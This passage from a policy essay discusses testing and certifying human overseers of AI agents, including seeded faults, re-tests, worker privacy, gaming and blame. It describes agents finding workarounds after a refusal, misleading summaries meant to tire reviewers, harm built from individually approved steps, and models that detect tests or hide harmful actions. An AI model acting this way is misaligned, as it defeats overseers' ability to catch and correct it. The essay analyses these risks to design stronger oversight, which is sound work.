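But safety now depends on the sorting, so the test has to cover that too. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions and the software wrongly approves 20 of them as low-risk. An overseer who catches 90% of the other 80 would score 90% on her test, but the firm would stop only 72 of the 100 harmful actions. An inspector should therefore plant some faults before the software does its sorting, as well as planting them on the overseer's screen.

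The inspector should also check what happens after a refusal. Salerno and colleagues note that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies a request. An agent refused permission to delete a folder might empty it instead. The Singapore Consensus describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Some of the planted faults should therefore come with a reassuring summary.

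Even a thorough test of this kind would miss harm that an agent does through a series of individually harmless steps. For example, an agent might read a customer list, copy it into a report and share the report with a supplier, with permission for each step. A firm can reduce this risk by restricting what the agent can read. The certificate should also name the types of action that a person supervises, because describing the whole agent as supervised would be false.

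### Models that change within weeks

A carmaker may sell the same type for years, while a provider may replace an agent's model several times a year and add tools at any time. The invoice firm's test takes about four weeks, so if the provider changed the model every six weeks, the firm would have an up-to-date result for only two of every six weeks. The provider may not control the timing, since the underlying model often comes from another company.

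To handle updates, vehicle authorities tie approval to a software version and decide which changes need new tests. The European Commission also requires that roadworthiness inspectors be able to check the integrity of the distraction-warning software, where the vehicle's technology allows it. A rule for agents could combine the two ideas by requiring re-tests after certain changes and at fixed intervals. The table gives an invented example.

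| Event | Re-test |
|---|---|
| New version of the model, or a redesigned approval screen | Ten seeded faults for each overseer |
| New tool that can do serious harm | Full test, with faults that involve the tool |
| Six months without either | Ten seeded faults for each overseer |

At the invoice firm's rate of nine seeded faults a day, the short test would take less than a week for all four overseers. If the pass mark is nine out of ten, an overseer who still catches 95% of faults passes 91% of the time, one who has fallen to 80% passes 38% of the time, and one who has fallen to 60% passes 5% of the time. The short test can therefore reveal a collapse but not a modest decline, which would show up later in the results from faults the firm keeps seeding in daily work.

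A short test is defensible because some of what it measures doesn't depend on the model. For example, an altered account number looks the same whichever model processed the invoice. But a new model may make different mistakes or explain them more convincingly.

Regulators could also approve some changes in advance. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* points to the change plans that the US Food and Drug Administration uses for medical devices. In these plans, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will validate them and what risks they bring. An agent's provider could similarly commit to a set of tests for every new model, and the authority would need to approve the plan only once.

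Re-test triggers don't work for an agent that changes without a new version, for instance by remembering earlier tasks and adapting to them. Nannini and colleagues discuss where anticipated adaptation ends and a "substantial modification" under the AI Act begins, but no version number marks that point. Regular re-tests would detect such a change only after a delay.

### Testing overseers means monitoring workers

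Driver-monitoring cameras are usually used on people in their own cars, whereas the overseers being tested are employees, who can't easily refuse. Their employer could use the scores to discipline or dismiss them.

The European Commission sets three privacy rules for ADDW, the distraction warning. The system must work without biometric data that identify anyone in the vehicle, so it may use camera images but not to identify the driver. It may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, inside a "closed-loop system". Any processing of personal data must also comply with EU data-protection law. Separately, EU vehicle law prohibits giving third parties access to the data and requires that the data be deleted immediately after processing, so the car can warn a driver without anyone else learning that she was distracted.

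Employers can get much more information from systems they install themselves. TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring* describes equipment for heavy vehicles that may also send fleet managers information about alerts.

A regulator could copy the closed loop for checking that an overseer is present. The software needs to confirm that an authorised person has answered a request within the last five minutes, and it can then delete that information.

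Seeded faults can't work this way, because measuring a person's detection rate takes weeks. Pooling the results would protect privacy but could hide a weak overseer. Suppose three overseers catch 99% of faults and a fourth catches 70%. Their average is about 92%, above the 90% that the invoice firm requires, even though the fourth overseer checks a quarter of the payments.

The firm therefore has to keep individual results for a time. Under the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, it needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for the data, and it may collect only what that purpose requires and keep it no longer than necessary. An independent tester could hold the scores and tell the firm only who had passed. The firm would lose little, since a score out of 46 is too unreliable for ranking people.

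The AI Act makes it riskier to monitor supervisors of AI agents with cameras, as cars monitor drivers. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, but the law firm Freshfields says this data includes typing patterns and body posture. The ban also binds employers that use such systems and extends to virtual workplaces, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

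*Prohibited practices*, a list of examples from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes an AI system that monitors the attention of students or teachers, although attention is not obviously an emotion. According to the law firm CMS, physical states are exempt, so a system may detect a pilot's fatigue to prevent accidents. But the line between physical states and emotions is not entirely clear, because fatigue can be a symptom of depression, as Langer and colleagues point out. The safety exception would probably not help the invoice firm, because an accountant who checks invoices protects money rather than anyone's health. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2025), reports that the Commission wants the exception read narrowly.

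An employer that used a gaze camera to demonstrate effective oversight could break a ban already in force to meet a duty that doesn't apply until December 2027. Seeded faults avoid this risk because they record decisions about payments without inferring anything from people's faces or typing. The privacy objection is a strong reason not to measure eyes and keystrokes, which are weak evidence of oversight anyway. For seeded faults, it is a reason to limit who sees the scores and how they may use them.

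### Firms and models that game the test

If a test result determines whether a firm may use an agent, the firm has a reason to improve the result rather than the supervision. It could plant faults that are easy to spot, hold the test in a quiet week or warn its staff in advance. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by installing software in its diesel cars that detected the test and fully applied the pollution controls only then.

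Firms can also try to avoid the rules altogether. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, observes that organisations can get round limits on automated decisions by adding a person who rubber-stamps the output. Laux and Ruschemeier point to another route in the AI Act, which lets a provider assess for itself whether its system is exempt from the high-risk rules. One exemption covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper review, but people may rely on such a system more than its provider intended.

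Providers may also design systems that encourage overseers to reject too many outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier warn of this because the AI Act mentions the tendency to trust a system too much but not the tendency to trust it too little. Excessive rejection harms the deployer and the people whose sound applications are rejected. A test with a limit on false alarms, like the one for the invoice firm, removes this incentive.

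Most other tricks by firms have familiar remedies. An outsider can choose faults at random and plant them in ordinary work. Courts can also look beyond a person's formal role. Laux and Ruschemeier cite the *SCHUFA* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a lender had based its decision decisively on an automated credit score. If so, the score could count as an automated decision under the GDPR, even if an employee had the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a firm can meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still make automated decisions as the GDPR defines them.

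A harder problem is that advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. Developers and outside researchers have found this in recent evaluations.

This doesn't have to affect the overseer's detection rate, because separate software can plant faults without the agent's knowledge. It matters more for tests of the agent itself, such as a test of whether it stops when told to. A model that stops promptly in every test might not stop promptly in real use. An inspector should therefore test a stop mechanism that the model can't influence, such as software that cuts off its access to the bank.

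A capable model might still hide a harmful action better than any tester would, and no such mechanism solves that problem. An overseer who catches 95% of the planted faults may catch a far smaller share of the harmful actions a model hides.

### A pass that shifts the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how human operators take the blame when automated systems they barely controlled fail. Elish calls these operators "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology.

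One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots, who had made serious mistakes, but Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on other aircraft of the same model.

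Elish traces part of the problem to certification, under which an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot had not malfunctioned, so "the only possible malfunction, systemically, is the human pilot".

A certificate for overseers could have the same effect. After paying a forged invoice, a firm could point to its working stop button, the ten-minute hold and the accountant's test result, and conclude that she must have been careless.

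Htin recounts that after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with the victim's family, while the safety driver faced a charge of negligent homicide. The driver had reportedly been streaming a television show, but Uber's software had also failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the car's original safety features were off while that software was driving. Htin argues that a regulator who requires a task that people can't reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach their duty.

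Green makes a similar argument about governments, based on a survey of 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. In Green's view, people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. The evidence on drivers and on people who supervise AI agents largely supports the claim that people can't do this oversight.

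Overseers themselves may not place more blame on an AI system or its developer when the system limits their choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had people oversee an AI system that left them six, four, two or one way to intervene. Participants assigned about the same responsibility to the AI and its developer in all four conditions, even when the system had left them no choice.

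The best reply is that Elish and Green both object mainly to untested oversight. Elish complains that certification covers the machine but not how people interact with it. A seeded-fault test measures that interaction. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit their reasons to public review. A test could supply some of that evidence.

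A published pass mark can also protect overseers, because it shows that the regulator expects some misses. If one in 1,000 of the invoice firm's payments is harmful, each of its four overseers sees about 28 harmful payments a year. An overseer who catches 95% of them has a 76% chance of missing at least one that year. Even at 99%, the chance is about 25%, so a single miss is poor evidence of carelessness.

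Laux and Ruschemeier reach a similar conclusion about automation bias. A single decision will rarely prove such bias, so they expect courts to rely on experts who review many decisions and the conditions in which people made them, including the time stamps. They also argue that deployers should share the provider's duty to make overseers aware of the bias, because deployers control workload and other causes. They think an on-screen notice is not enough to meet this duty, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. On that reading, a failed test should count against the firms that designed the system and organised the work, not against the accountant.

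A careful investigation can keep the operator from being blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Elish notes that the public learned of them only after months of inquiry had found fault with the manufacturer, and a newspaper blamed a "Computer Mistake" in its headline.

A test can't determine who is legally responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight is a control that a deployer must put in place, while accountability for personal data stays with the organisation. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviews the agent's actions. A regulator should therefore state in the rule that passing the test does not transfer responsibility to the overseer. Without that clause, this may be the most serious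 of the six objections, because a more convincing test would make it easier to blame the overseer.

### Agents that need no supervisor

If people supervise machines badly, regulators could instead require the maker to show that an agent is safe without a person to catch its errors. The UN's draft regulation on automated driving takes this approach, and ETSC prefers it to assisted driving. According to Elish, Google changed the focus of its self-driving programme after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", which arises when the car does all the driving except in the most difficult situations.

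In one respect, this is easier to show for agents than for cars, because agents can build up a record quickly. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one payment in 100,000 is harmful, a provider needs about 300,000 payments without a harmful one. The invoice firm would take more than two and a half years to make that many, but a provider with 100 such customers would take about seven working days. Somebody would still have to check that none of the payments was harmful, and a good record is little evidence of how the agent would handle a new kind of forgery.

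The approach is realistic where the worst possible outcome is small and software outside the model enforces the limits. A traveller could let an agent rebook her flight unsupervised if it can buy only refundable tickets for up to €500 and can't write to anyone but her, since she can cancel a mistaken booking. Giving the same agent free access to her bank account and inbox would not be realistic, because a false instruction in an email could then cost the traveller her savings.

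It is also unrealistic for now where an error can do lasting harm and no automatic check can recognise the error, as when an agent rejects job applicants. Better models may change this, but the provider would have to show that they do for each use.

Self-driving cars sometimes need a person too. The European Commission lets a manufacturer switch off the distraction warning while another system does all the driving, but only if that system has suitable driver monitoring. A regulator could similarly let an agent take reversible, low-stakes actions alone and require the provider to block all others unless a tested overseer approved them.
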